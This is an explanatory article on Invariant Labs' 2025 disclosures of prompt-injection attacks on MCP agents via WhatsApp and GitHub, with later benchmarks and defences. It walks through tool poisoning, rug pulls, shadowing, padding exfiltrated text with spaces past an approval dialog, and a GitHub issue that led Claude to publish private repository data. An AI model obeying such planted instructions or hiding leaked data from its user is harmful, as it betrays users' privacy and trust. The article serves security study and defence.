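# Invariant Labs' WhatsApp and GitHub MCP exploit disclosures of 2025

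## How agents use MCP, and who Invariant Labs were

In the spring of 2025 Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published two demonstrations in which an AI agent passed its user's private data to an outsider. An agent is a language model that carries out a user's request by calling tools, often several in a row. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed an agent leaking WhatsApp messages and contacts. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed one leaking data from private repositories, the project folders that programmers keep on the code-hosting site GitHub. In each case the attacker put text where the agent would read it, and the agent acted on it as though the user had asked. Neither attack broke WhatsApp's encryption or needed a bug in GitHub's code.

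Both attacks ran over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which AI applications connect to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024, as Granados (2026) recounts for the Agentic AI Foundation. With a common protocol, a programmer can write the connection to a service once and every compatible application can use it. By June 2026 over half of developers had MCP servers installed, according to telemetry from the security company Snyk that appears in SC Media's *Snyk launches Evo Agentic Development Security to govern AI coding agents* (2026). (That presumably means developers who use Snyk's products, so the share among all developers may differ.)

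### The parts of MCP

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, such as reading GitHub issues or sending WhatsApp messages. Some servers run on the user's own computer and others on a provider's machines. Here, as in Invariant's posts, an MCP client is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, and it connects the model to the servers. The official overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls that application the "host" and uses "client" for a component inside it that holds the connection to one server.

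Every tool has a tool description, text from the server that tells the model what the tool does and how to use it. After a call, the tool returns data to the model, called the tool output. The attackers put their text in the descriptions and outputs.

### One harmless request

Suppose a user of Claude Desktop has connected a weather server and a WhatsApp server, and types, "Tell Anna what the weather is like in New York."

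1. Before the user types anything, the client asks each server for its tools. Each server sends back a list with a name, a description in ordinary prose and a formal statement of the inputs for every tool. The weather tool needs one input, a location.
2. The client merges the lists into one and puts it into the model's context, the body of text from which the model produces its next output. The user's request goes into the same context.
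3. The model produces a proposed call: the name of the weather tool, with "New York" as the location. The model has no connection to the weather service. All it can do is write out the call.
4. The client shows the user the proposed call and waits for approval, unless the user has earlier chosen "always allow".
5. The client sends the call to the weather server. The server returns a line or two of text on temperature and cloud, and the client adds this to the context.
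6. The model now proposes a second call, this time to the WhatsApp tool for sending messages, with Anna as the recipient and the weather in the body. The client asks for approval again and sends the call to the WhatsApp server, whose answer also goes into the context. Then the model writes its reply to the user.

The two servers never exchanged anything directly. The model copied one server's information from its context into the arguments of a call to the other. The user connected both servers so that the agent could do this, for example to put a weather report in a message, but the same ability also lets it put a chat history in one.

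The weather tool's description also stayed in the context while the model composed the WhatsApp call. It would have been there even if the user had not asked about the weather. A server can therefore add text to the model's context without anybody calling its tools. The current documentation allows clients with many servers to load tools on demand, which somewhat limits this. The protocol also lets a server change its tools after the user has connected it, and a client that detects the change fetches the new descriptions and gives them to the model.

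### What the confirmation step protects

Step 4 is the only point at which a person can stop a bad call, and the protocol recommends it but doesn't require it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, says there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call, and clients "SHOULD" show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. It also lets applications design the interaction as they like. The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), included all of this advice five months before Invariant's first post. The protocol's designers had therefore foreseen that data could leak through tool calls, and had left it to each application to address the risk.

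Applications handled confirmation unevenly. In Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer tested Cursor and found that it asked for confirmation, but even the expanded dialog left out part of what the tool was about to send. In their test, the missing part was a private key, the secret file a programmer uses to log in to other machines. A user who clicked "approve" had not been careless, because the dialog never displayed the key.

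Claude Desktop also asks before each call by default, but according to the GitHub post, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Invariant gave no figures for this, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports it as something the researchers suspect. It is still plausible. DevClass points to confirmation fatigue, because an agent may make many calls during a programming task, and approval protects users only if they check every detail of each call.

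### Indirect prompt injection

By the end of the request above, the model's context held the user's sentence, the tool descriptions from both servers and the outputs of two calls. These come from parties who deserve different amounts of trust. Only the user is entitled to decide what the agent should do. A tool description can legitimately instruct the model on how to use that tool, while a weather report should serve only as information about the weather. But all of it reaches the model as text. Applications label the pieces, for example as the user's turn or a tool's output, and developers train models to give the labels weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 survey, calls such labels useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

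An attacker can use this by writing instructions into content that an agent will read while working for someone else. This is called indirect prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and the researchers found that text on the page could steer its answers even when a human reader could not see that text. They also described a then-hypothetical attack in which a personal assistant reads an email containing planted instructions, looks up personal data and sends it out by email. Invariant demonstrated something close to this in April 2025, using WhatsApp instead of email. The main difference by then was that ordinary users had such assistants, and MCP had made them easy to assemble.

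Programmers usually explain prompt injection by comparing it to SQL injection, one of the oldest weaknesses of websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database execute it. In both attacks, data is treated as instructions. Invariant's researchers made the same comparison because they had to shape their WhatsApp message to fit the data around it, much as early SQL attackers fitted their input to the surrounding query.

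Websites can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, but language models have no equivalent defence. In a parameterised query, the program sends the database a query with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, with no separate category for instructions. Training a model to favour its user's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes an attack less likely to succeed but cannot guarantee protection as a parameterised query does. David C expects that no method will ever provide that guarantee.

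*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a 2026 paper, makes the point more formally. It proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent trusted and untrusted text in the same way and don't enforce a separation between them. The proof does not rule out perfect prevention in an architecture that keeps them apart, but even that might not be enough for agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, also from 2026, notes that false data can do damage through a tool's arguments even when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, if a planted message says that Anna has a new phone number, an agent that obeys only its user may still send private messages meant for her to the wrong person.

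David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. This describes the Invariant attacks better than the SQL comparison does, because the agent could read chats and private repositories that the attacker could not. On this view, it makes sense to ask what an agent could do when an injection succeeds.

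### Invariant Labs

The company came out of ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). Marc Fischer, the chief executive, and Luca Beurer-Kellner, the chief technology officer, wrote the April posts. Beurer-Kellner wrote the GitHub post with Marco Milanta, a research engineer. Professors Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr were also part of the leadership. The team had done research on agent security before it had a product for MCP. Snyk Labs (2025) mentions its AgentDojo project, a test of how well agents withstand prompt injection, which won first prize in the SafeBench competition.

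Invariant's Guardrails product puts a layer of rules around an agent and can block its calls, for example to stop it from accessing two repositories in one session. Its open-source scanner, MCP-scan, checks the tool descriptions of the MCP servers on a user's machine for hidden instructions and for changes made since the user approved them. MCP-scan sends tool names and descriptions to Invariant for part of the analysis, so people who ran the free scanner also supplied the company with research data.

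The disclosures and the business ran side by side:

- 1 April 2025: Invariant publishes its notice on tool poisoning, which is indirect prompt injection placed in a tool description.
- 7 April: the first WhatsApp attack, which uses a malicious MCP server.
- 9 April: Invariant adds a second WhatsApp attack, which needs only an incoming message.
- 11 April: the company releases MCP-scan.
- 26 May: the GitHub attack, and with it the term "toxic agent flow".
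- 24 June: Snyk announces that it has acquired Invariant Labs.
- 29 July: Invariant, now part of Snyk, presents toxic flow analysis, a method of finding possible harmful sequences of tool calls in advance.

Invariant sold defences against the attacks it published. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) gives the company's own tool poisoning and WhatsApp findings as the reason for the scanner. Less than two weeks later, Invariant Labs' *Announcing our partnership with Smithery* (2025) reported that Smithery, an online registry of MCP servers, was using the tool to scan every server it listed. The WhatsApp post twice invites readers to sign up for Guardrails. The GitHub post recommends a free measure, giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, but then calls ordinary token permissions too rigid and proposes Guardrails as the better way. DevClass noticed the promotion and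 added that such products are not a complete fix either.

Invariant's commercial interest is no reason to doubt that the attacks worked. The company printed the planted texts in its WhatsApp post and put the full record of the agent's actions in the GitHub attack online, so outsiders could check what happened. Simon Willison, an independent developer who had been writing about prompt injection since 2022, reviewed the April demonstrations within days and found the WhatsApp one "even more concerning" than the earlier tool poisoning one. The commercial interest matters more for claims that readers cannot check in this way, such as the claim that many users approve everything. Invariant Labs (2025), the post on toxic flow analysis, makes two more, that existing security products could not deal with these attacks and that the company's new method was the first principled approach to the problem.

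Snyk, a Boston company that sells security tools to software developers, did not disclose what it paid for Invariant. In its announcement, Snyk (2025) credited Invariant with discovering and naming tool poisoning and "MCP rug pulls", in which a server changes a tool description after the user has approved the tool. By 29 July, when Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) appeared alongside Invariant's own post, users could run MCP-scan from Snyk's command-line program. Snyk described the GitHub exploit less accurately than the researchers had. On the day of the purchase, Snyk Labs wrote that GitHub's MCP server had weaknesses that attackers could use to execute malicious code. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner had demonstrated a data leak and had written that the server's code was not at fault.

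## Hidden instructions in tool descriptions and messages: the WhatsApp attacks

The first WhatsApp attack combined tool poisoning, the rug pull and shadowing, three techniques that Invariant Labs had described six days earlier in its notice of 1 April 2025. Tool poisoning works because many clients show the user a short summary of a tool while the model receives the whole description. In shadowing, a tool description from one server changes how the agent uses another server's tools.

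### The notice of 1 April 2025

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer tried tool poisoning and shadowing on Cursor, each time with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. In the first test, the tool had an unnecessary third input, a free-text note. In the tool's description, the researchers instructed the model to fill the note with the contents of Cursor's MCP configuration file and the user's private SSH key file. They also instructed it to talk to the user about arithmetic and not mention the files. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read both files and sent their contents to the server. The configuration file typically holds credentials for the user's other MCP servers, so leaking it can give an attacker access to several services.

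The second test added a trusted server with a tool for sending email. The researchers wrote in the addition tool's description that all email had to go to one particular address, supposedly to avoid a technical problem. Cursor's agent then sent every email to that address, even when the user had named someone else, and it didn't have to call the addition tool for this to happen. The changed recipient was visible only in the arguments of the tool calls.

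Invariant Labs called this a critical vulnerability in MCP and named Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier among the affected providers, although both experiments ran on Cursor. The security company Trail of Bits provided some independent support in *Jumping the line*, which calls the same weakness "line jumping" because the malicious text reaches the model before there is any tool call for the user to refuse. In its example, a tool description contains the false claim that the user's operating system needs a certain prefix on every command. The prefix lets anyone on the machine read and change the user's home directory. Claude Desktop followed the instruction when it used other servers' tools.

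Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, disagreed that the protocol was at fault, arguing that the same kind of attack can happen whenever a model has tools and reads untrusted text. That seems right about the cause, but the rug pull does depend on how MCP clients handle changes to tool descriptions, and Willison thought clients could prevent it.

### The first attack: a fact of the day

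The WhatsApp server in the experiments was whatsapp-mcp, an unofficial open-source program that lets an agent read and send messages from a personal WhatsApp account. Invariant Labs connected it to Cursor together with a server under the attacker's control. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker's server offers a tool that returns a fact of the day. Its description is one harmless sentence, and the user approves it.
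2. The second time the server starts, it supplies a different description under the same tool name. Some clients displayed descriptions at installation, but they did not notify users of later changes.
3. The new description contains a false account of how to send WhatsApp messages. Supposedly every message must go to a "proxy" number, which is the attacker's, with the real recipient's name in the body. The proxy also supposedly needs a copy of the user's latest messages as proof of identity. The attacker adds that messages will otherwise fail, and that the user needn't hear about any of this.
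4. The user asks the agent to list recent chats. The trusted WhatsApp server returns them, and they stay in the model's context.
5. The user asks the agent to send someone a "Hi". The model proposes a call to the trusted server's sending tool, with the attacker's number as the recipient. The body starts with the greeting, continues with a long run of spaces, and ends with the real recipient and the chat list.
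6. The user approves the call, and the WhatsApp server sends the message from the user's own account.

The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool, so the log would have shown only calls to the trusted WhatsApp tools. The attacker didn't need a server to collect the data, because WhatsApp delivered it to the attacker's phone. The friend who was supposed to get the "Hi" would presumably get nothing unless the attacker forwarded it. Invariant Labs pointed out that an attacker could also make the attack hard to trace by switching on the malicious description only briefly or only for certain users.

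### Why approval and sandboxing did not help

Cursor did ask the user to confirm the message. The dialog showed a phone number instead of a contact's name, and few people know their contacts' numbers by heart. Only the greeting was visible, because the spaces had pushed the rest of the message past the right edge of the box. Cursor also hid the horizontal scrollbar, so a user had little reason to suspect there was more.

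Better display would have defeated this trick, but it might not stop others. Willison noted that an attacker can have the model encode the stolen messages so that they look like meaningless characters. Trail of Bits also pointed out that people often use AI assistants for work at the edge of their expertise, where it is hard for them to spot a harmful detail in what they are approving.

Sandboxing also fails because it limits only what a program can do on a computer, such as which files it can open. The malicious server opened no files and made no suspicious connections. It returned a list of tools with descriptions, as every MCP server must. The WhatsApp server also did its normal job when it sent a message at the agent's request. Restricting either server would not have stopped the attack unless it also stopped the user from sending WhatsApp messages.

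### The second attack: an incoming message

The first attack requires the victim to install the attacker's server, which is a significant obstacle. On 9 April Invariant Labs added an experiment that does not require this. The attacker needs only the victim's WhatsApp number to send them a message containing the instructions. When the agent later lists the victim's chats, the tool output includes that message. Willison, writing about the first attack the same day, had asked what would happen if somebody sent such a message.

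The text from the first experiment did not work when the researchers sent it unchanged as a message. The chat-listing tool returns structured records with labelled fields, such as the last sender. The researchers began the message with characters that imitated the end of a record, which made the instructions that followed seem to be outside the message. They also asked the model to repeat the instructions to itself as something important to remember. With these changes, Cursor's agent again redirected an outgoing message, and this time it attached the phone numbers of the user's recent contacts.

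This experiment leaked contacts but not chats. However, the researchers had asked for phone numbers in the second text and reported no attempt to get chats the same way, so we can't tell from this result whether that would have failed.

Invariant Labs found the second attack somewhat harder and suggested that models may give instructions in tool outputs less authority than those in tool descriptions. Developers train some models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks sources by how much authority their instructions should have. The researchers also thought that tool outputs were less prominent in the model's context.

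A later paper, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), complicates the point about prominence. Wang and colleagues took malicious texts that other researchers had written for tool outputs and put them in tool descriptions. On one small model, Qwen3-8b, at most 0.1% of these attacks succeeded, while texts written for descriptions succeeded 14.0% of the time, or 41.8% with the model's reasoning mode on. Wang and colleagues suggested that a tool output is more prominent than a description because it is the newest thing in the context. They also noted that the transplanted texts did not specify when the model should act. In both studies, text written for one place worked badly in the other. Neither study tested the same instruction, adapted to each place, on the same model, so they don't settle whether outputs have less authority.

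### What the two experiments showed

Invariant Labs wrote that the first attack could take the user's "entire WhatsApp chat history when in context". The planted text asked for the result of an earlier chat listing, so the attacker got only what that tool had returned in the session, and nothing if the agent had not listed any chats. The attack did not reach messages in the WhatsApp database that the agent had not loaded.

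The attack bypassed WhatsApp's encryption without breaking it. The encryption protects messages only in transit between devices, and whatsapp-mcp handles them after decryption, on the user's computer. DEV.co, a site that assesses open-source software, warns that the program stores messages there in plain text. The attack sent the stolen data in an ordinary WhatsApp message, which the attacker could read as its intended recipient.

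The post includes screenshots of successful runs on Cursor, but not the number of failed attempts or the name of the model Cursor was using. It is good evidence that the attacks were possible in April 2025. Success rates for attacks of this kind have to come from later work.

### How often tool poisoning works

Wang and colleagues built the MCPTox benchmark from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They put a poisoned description next to each server's genuine tools, gave the model a harmless request and checked whether it wrote a call to a genuine tool that would do what the attacker wanted. The attacks' average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

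One of their three attack types, parameter tampering, closely resembles the WhatsApp attack. The user asks for an email or similar action, and the poisoned description makes the model change a detail such as the recipient. This type was also the most effective, at 46.7% on average, which may be because the model still calls the tool the user wanted, with just one value wrong. Models rarely refused outright. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases.

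Invariant had wrapped its instructions in a tag marking them as important. When Wang and colleagues added such a tag to their own texts, the average success rate across all models rose by 2.0 percentage points, but the rate for parameter tampering on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 47.7% to 6.4%.

In July 2026 Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios. They ran the tools for real, with a planted secret and a server of their own to catch it. Overall 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but the range among models was enormous:

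| Model | Attack success rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Wang and colleagues had found that more capable models were often easier to attack because they followed instructions better. That was no longer true of Anthropic's models by 2026, though Mistral's newer model was easier to attack than its older one. For the overall figure, Shaikh and Montaruli counted an attack as successful once the agent issued the harmful call. They confirmed that the secret reached their server in only 12.1% of those successes, largely because many of the calls went to the test's dummy tools, which could not transmit anything.

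Rates close to zero are still encouraging, but both studies used fixed attack texts. Shaikh and Montaruli drew theirs from published techniques, and they acknowledge that a model may do well partly because its training data included similar attacks. A real attacker can keep rewriting the message, as Invariant did when its first WhatsApp message failed.

Results are more mixed for WebMCP, a variant of the protocol for web browsers. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 called the malicious tool in 0% to 50% of tests when the attack relied on the wording of the tool's description. Claude failed every test of two other attacks, which needed only the tool's presence.

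### How the developers responded

Invariant Labs reported no reply from Cursor or from Meta, WhatsApp's owner. Meta did not write whatsapp-mcp, and the attack did not rely on a flaw in WhatsApp.

The maintainer of whatsapp-mcp put a warning in the project's README, its introductory page. The copy at Claude Marketplaces, an online directory, cautions that the server is "subject to the lethal trifecta" (an agent's dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) and that private data could leak as a result. The warning is accurate, but it leaves the user to deal with the problem. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* introduced the term in June 2025, so this version of the warning was written at least two months after the attack.

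Clients had improved unevenly by November 2025. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them with four attacks, the first of which closely copied Invariant's addition tool. Cursor failed all four. Its agent read the configuration file and a secret file and passed both on, while the user saw a request to add two numbers. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue resisted the file-reading attack, and the other three clients gave partial protection. Claude Desktop users still had to scroll sideways to read long inputs in full, the same weakness that had hidden the stolen chats in April. None of the seven clients systematically screened tool descriptions.

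Huang and colleagues concluded that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their data support this only weakly. Most of the other clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Cursor ran a mix of models on its default setting, and the researchers credit the model for the refusals in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the same models through twelve frameworks, the software libraries from which programmers build agents, and nine of the twelve had nearly identical success rates, between 23% and 26%. None of the twelve deliberately checked descriptions or compared them with earlier versions. Frameworks are not finished applications like Cursor, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but the second is better controlled and suggests that the model matters more.

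In April 2025 Invariant Labs recommended that clients display full tool descriptions and "pin" them by storing a fingerprint of each description at approval and checking it again before use. Pinning would have detected the fact-of-the-day tool's changed description on its second launch. The specification in force at the time, Model Context Protocol (2025), only advised servers to send a notification when their list of tools changed. The November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), still used "SHOULD" for human approval of tool calls, which Willison had urged developers to read as "MUST". As of April 2026 PolicyLayer, a security vendor, found no mechanism in the specification for requiring new approval after a change. The revision of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026), removed sessions from the protocol and no longer allows tool lists to vary from one connection to the next,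 though a malicious server can still change its list over time.

When Shaikh and Montaruli reported the rug pull to the maintainers of MCP's software development kit, the maintainers rejected the report. They answered that protection comes from reviewing tool calls in the host application, and that notifying the client of a changed description doesn't help because the attacker controls the notification. They were right about the notification, since a malicious server can simply not send one. But the client has to receive the new description for the attack to work, so it can compare that text with a saved copy even if the server doesn't announce the change. Reviewing tool calls also failed as a safeguard in the WhatsApp attack.

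The protocol's maintainers have put more work into annotations, which are optional labels a server uses to describe a tool, such as marking it read-only. In March 2026 they acknowledged in Model Context Protocol (2026) that a malicious server can lie in its annotations and that these labels do nothing to make a model resist injection. They also wrote that most clients trust a server once the user has installed it, which the attacker in the first WhatsApp experiment exploited.

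Screening descriptions for suspicious wording is harder than detecting that they have changed. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Most false alarms came from descriptions that legitimately referred to another tool, much as a shadowing attack does. No scan of descriptions would have caught the second WhatsApp attack, because its instructions arrived in a message.

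### Microsoft's warning of June 2026

Microsoft published guidance on poisoned tool descriptions on 30 June 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026). It credited Invariant with first disclosing the technique and described how attackers could use it against a company's finance department.

In the scenario, staff have built an agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and connected it to an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. Somebody changes the description of the checking tool but leaves its name and visible summary alone. If the agent's configuration does not require approval for such changes, the new text takes effect at once. When an analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary to the server along with the normal request. The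 analyst gets a plausible answer and may see no alert.

This is a rug pull followed by tool poisoning, nearly fifteen months after the April notice. The attack sends the invoices out through the attacker's tool, as the first Cursor test did with the SSH key, so it is simpler than the WhatsApp attack. Microsoft's scenario is good evidence that the weakness persisted beyond the early hobbyist servers, in some configurations of a major commercial product.

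It is much less clear how often criminals use it. Microsoft wrote that these techniques had been "observed in 2026" against a growing range of enterprise agents, but it gave no numbers and named no victim. "Observed" could mean anything from a researcher's test to a theft. Microsoft also recommended a long list of its own security products in the same guidance. Two months earlier, PolicyLayer had looked for a confirmed rug pull against a named victim and found none.

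Microsoft advised treating every MCP server as part of the supply chain and reviewing a changed description as carefully as a change to the agent's own instructions. But its security response centre rejected a report from Shaikh and Montaruli of a related weakness in AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents. It said that the attacker must already control the MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted.

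## The GitHub attack and the idea of a toxic agent flow

The attacker in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration did not control an MCP server and needed only a GitHub account. Anyone with an account can normally post an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. An agent that helps a programmer maintain the project will then read the issue, much as the agent in the second WhatsApp experiment read an incoming message.

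### The demonstration of 26 May 2025

Invariant Labs created a demo account with one public repository, a simple Pacman game, and several private ones that held personal projects and documents. The user worked in Claude Desktop with Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time, and had connected GitHub's official MCP server. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, later reconstructed the tool calls. Put together with Invariant's account, the attack went like this:

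1. On 23 May Milanta opened an issue on the Pacman repository. In it he praised the game, regretted that its author was not better known, and proposed adding a section about the author to the README, using whatever the author's other repositories contained. He also wanted a list of those repositories, and claimed that the author did not care about privacy.
2. The user asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues. The agent called the tool that lists issues, and Milanta's text entered the model's context.
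3. The agent listed every repository it could access, including the private ones, and read their README files.
4. The agent wrote the new section and submitted it to the Pacman repository as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.
5. The agent wrote a reply to Milanta, reporting that it had done what he wanted.

The pull request revealed the user's salary, their plan to move to South America, and the names of private projects, including one called Jupiter Star. The owner could still reject the change, but this would not undo the leak. As heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, the information never reached the README itself, but everyone can see a pull request in a public repository.

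Accounts of the user's request differ. In Invariant's example, the user asks the agent to "have a look at" the open issues, while in Ntousakis's reconstruction the user asks it to address them. Asking an agent to address issues more or less tells it to do what strangers suggest, which would include adding a README section about the author. But neither request gave the agent any reason to publish the contents of private repositories.

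The attack also depended on the user's setup. The access token, which determines the repositories an agent can read or change, covered both the public repository and the private ones. The user also had to approve each call or have chosen "Always Allow" beforehand. A user who checked every call would probably have had a better chance of catching this attack than the WhatsApp one, because the agent had to open private repositories by name before it published anything.

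Invariant wrote that the problem affects any agent that uses GitHub's server, whatever the model or client. The evidence it published was one recorded run with one model in one client. The broader claim rests on the argument that any agent that reads issues takes in text from strangers, and that no model reliably separates such text from its user's instructions. This is a good reason to think that all such agents are exposed, but it doesn't show that the attack would succeed against all of them, since models differed greatly in Shaikh and Montaruli's tool-poisoning tests. Invariant also wrote that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed the attack, but did not name them or say how many it had tried.

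### What counts as a toxic agent flow

Invariant introduced the term "toxic agent flow" for an attack in which indirect prompt injection sets off a harmful sequence of tool calls. Unlike in tool poisoning, every tool in the sequence may be trustworthy. The descriptions of GitHub's tools were accurate, so displaying them in full and checking them for changes would have revealed nothing wrong.

The server's tools listed issues, read files and opened a pull request as GitHub had designed them to, within the token's permissions. There was no bug in the server's code. Invariant still called the problem a "critical vulnerability" affecting the server, which is a confusing description of software that works as intended. heise wrote that the demonstration assumes a certain recklessness by the user, though it also blamed MCP for neglecting security.

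The term "toxic agent flow" is harder to distinguish from "lethal trifecta", which Willison applied to GitHub's server in a short comment on the exploit. Willison treats the trifecta as a set of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent can have all three for years without being attacked, while a toxic flow is a sequence of calls that uses them. In April, Willison had worried that users who combine several MCP servers could assemble the trifecta by accident, but GitHub's server provided all three capabilities on its own.

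The second WhatsApp experiment fits the definition of a toxic flow, since the attacker's text arrived in a message and the WhatsApp tools were not malicious. However, it shows that "sequence" has to cover more than the order of the tools. The user wanted the agent to send a message, and it did, but the planted text changed the recipient and the contents. A monitor that recorded only tool names would not have detected anything unusual.

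An attack in which a planted issue makes an agent delete the user's files, without leaking any data, falls outside the trifecta. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, says that the trifecta is about stealing data and that tools which can do damage without a leak raise a separate set of problems. Invariant's original definition of a toxic agent flow covers this attack because it requires only a harmful sequence. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference*, which lists the warnings its scanner can give, has a separate entry for a "destructive toxic flow". This flow needs a source of untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible harm, such as deleting a file or sending money.

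Later usage is less consistent. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a path from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to an exit, which excludes attacks that only delete files. Meta AI's *Agents Rule of Two* builds on the trifecta but widens its third property to changing state or communicating externally. It advises that an agent have at most two of the three properties in a session. An agent that reads web pages and can delete files has two, so it satisfies the rule unless the files count as a sensitive system. Invariant's broader definition handles this case better.

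Data can also end up in the wrong place without an attacker, but Invariant's definition of a toxic flow excludes such cases because nobody injected anything. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested five models on 147 tasks with several MCP servers and found that agents carried credentials across trust boundaries while faithfully doing what the user had asked. In one scenario, a company has an agent move a project from one directory to another, and a copy of its production credentials ends up outside the original access controls. A defence that looks only for planted instructions would miss this.

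### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs says it found the GitHub attack by running an automated analyser on GitHub's server. In July 2025 it presented the method as toxic flow analysis, which starts from the tools an agent has.

An ordinary program calls its functions in an order that a programmer wrote down, but an agent may use any combination of its tools, and Invariant concluded that a proper analysis has to consider every combination. By GitHub's count, its server has 13 tools for issues and 14 for pull requests. These 27 tools have 2^27 = 134,217,728 possible subsets, and one more tool would double the number. This count ignores the order of the calls, which matters in an attack because the agent must read the planted text first.

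Nobody can check these one by one, so the method uses labels. Snyk Labs describes two steps. The first is to build a graph of the sequences in which the agent might use its tools, with each tool's relevant properties attached. The second is to find the paths that would lead to a security violation and to score them. For a data leak the scanner looks for three labels:

- An untrusted content tool returns text that an attacker may have written.
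- A private data tool gives the agent something confidential.
- A public sink tool can send information to the attacker, for example by writing to a public repository or messaging an arbitrary phone number.

With three labels, 27 tools require 81 yes-or-no judgments, and a further tool adds only three. Applied to the tools in the GitHub attack, Invariant's definitions give roughly this:

| Tool | Untrusted content | Private data | Public sink |
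|---|---|---|---|
| List issues | Yes, in a public repository | Yes, in a private one | No |
| List repositories | No | Yes, the names of private projects | No |
| Read a file | Yes, if outsiders contributed to it | Yes, in a private repository | No |
| Open a pull request | No | No | Yes, in a public repository |

The path in the demonstration went from listing issues to listing repositories, reading files and opening a pull request. Snyk says the factors in its scoring include how sensitive the data is, how easy the attack would be, how much the agent can access and how it can send data out. A path that can send production secrets to any web address should therefore rank above one that exposes harmless details to an internal system. Neither company gives a scoring formula.

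In a typical MCP client the model can call any tool after any other, so the graph connects every tool to every other tool. A dangerous path then exists whenever all three labels occur somewhere in the agent's toolset, which is the same test as the lethal trifecta. The graph becomes more useful when something restricts the order of calls, such as a rule that blocks certain combinations, or when the analysis includes records of what agents actually did. Invariant says its method can also use such records.

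MCP-scan's analysis depends on accurate labels and a complete list of tools. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) explains that AI classifiers help produce the labels and gives an example of an incomplete list. In August 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs showed that a malicious ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work, could make Cursor leak credentials from the user's computer. An outsider might be able to create such a ticket by emailing a company's support address. MCP-scan would have missed this flow because it examined only servers that users had installed, while the attack relied on tools built into Cursor. Snyk then added an option to include the built-in tools.

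### False alarms

Many useful agents have all three labels. An email assistant, for example, reads messages from strangers, has access to private correspondence and can send mail, so it will always get a warning. The warning is correct because the flow is possible, but it doesn't help the user decide whether to keep the assistant.

Some warnings will also be wrong for the particular user. Snyk now distributes the scanner as Agent Scan, and the company's analysis still relies on tool names and descriptions, which don't show which repositories an access token covers. A user whose token covers only one public repository presumably still gets the same warning, even though the GitHub attack could not reach private data with that token.

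In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers, looking for ones that could form part of a toxic flow by taking in an attacker's text, collecting private data or sending it out. They found such tools on 370 servers (27.2%). Their "parasitic toolchain attack" is essentially a toxic flow that leaks data, and they stress that an attacker can combine tools from several servers. A scanner that warned about every possible combination could therefore give many warnings to a user with only a few popular servers.

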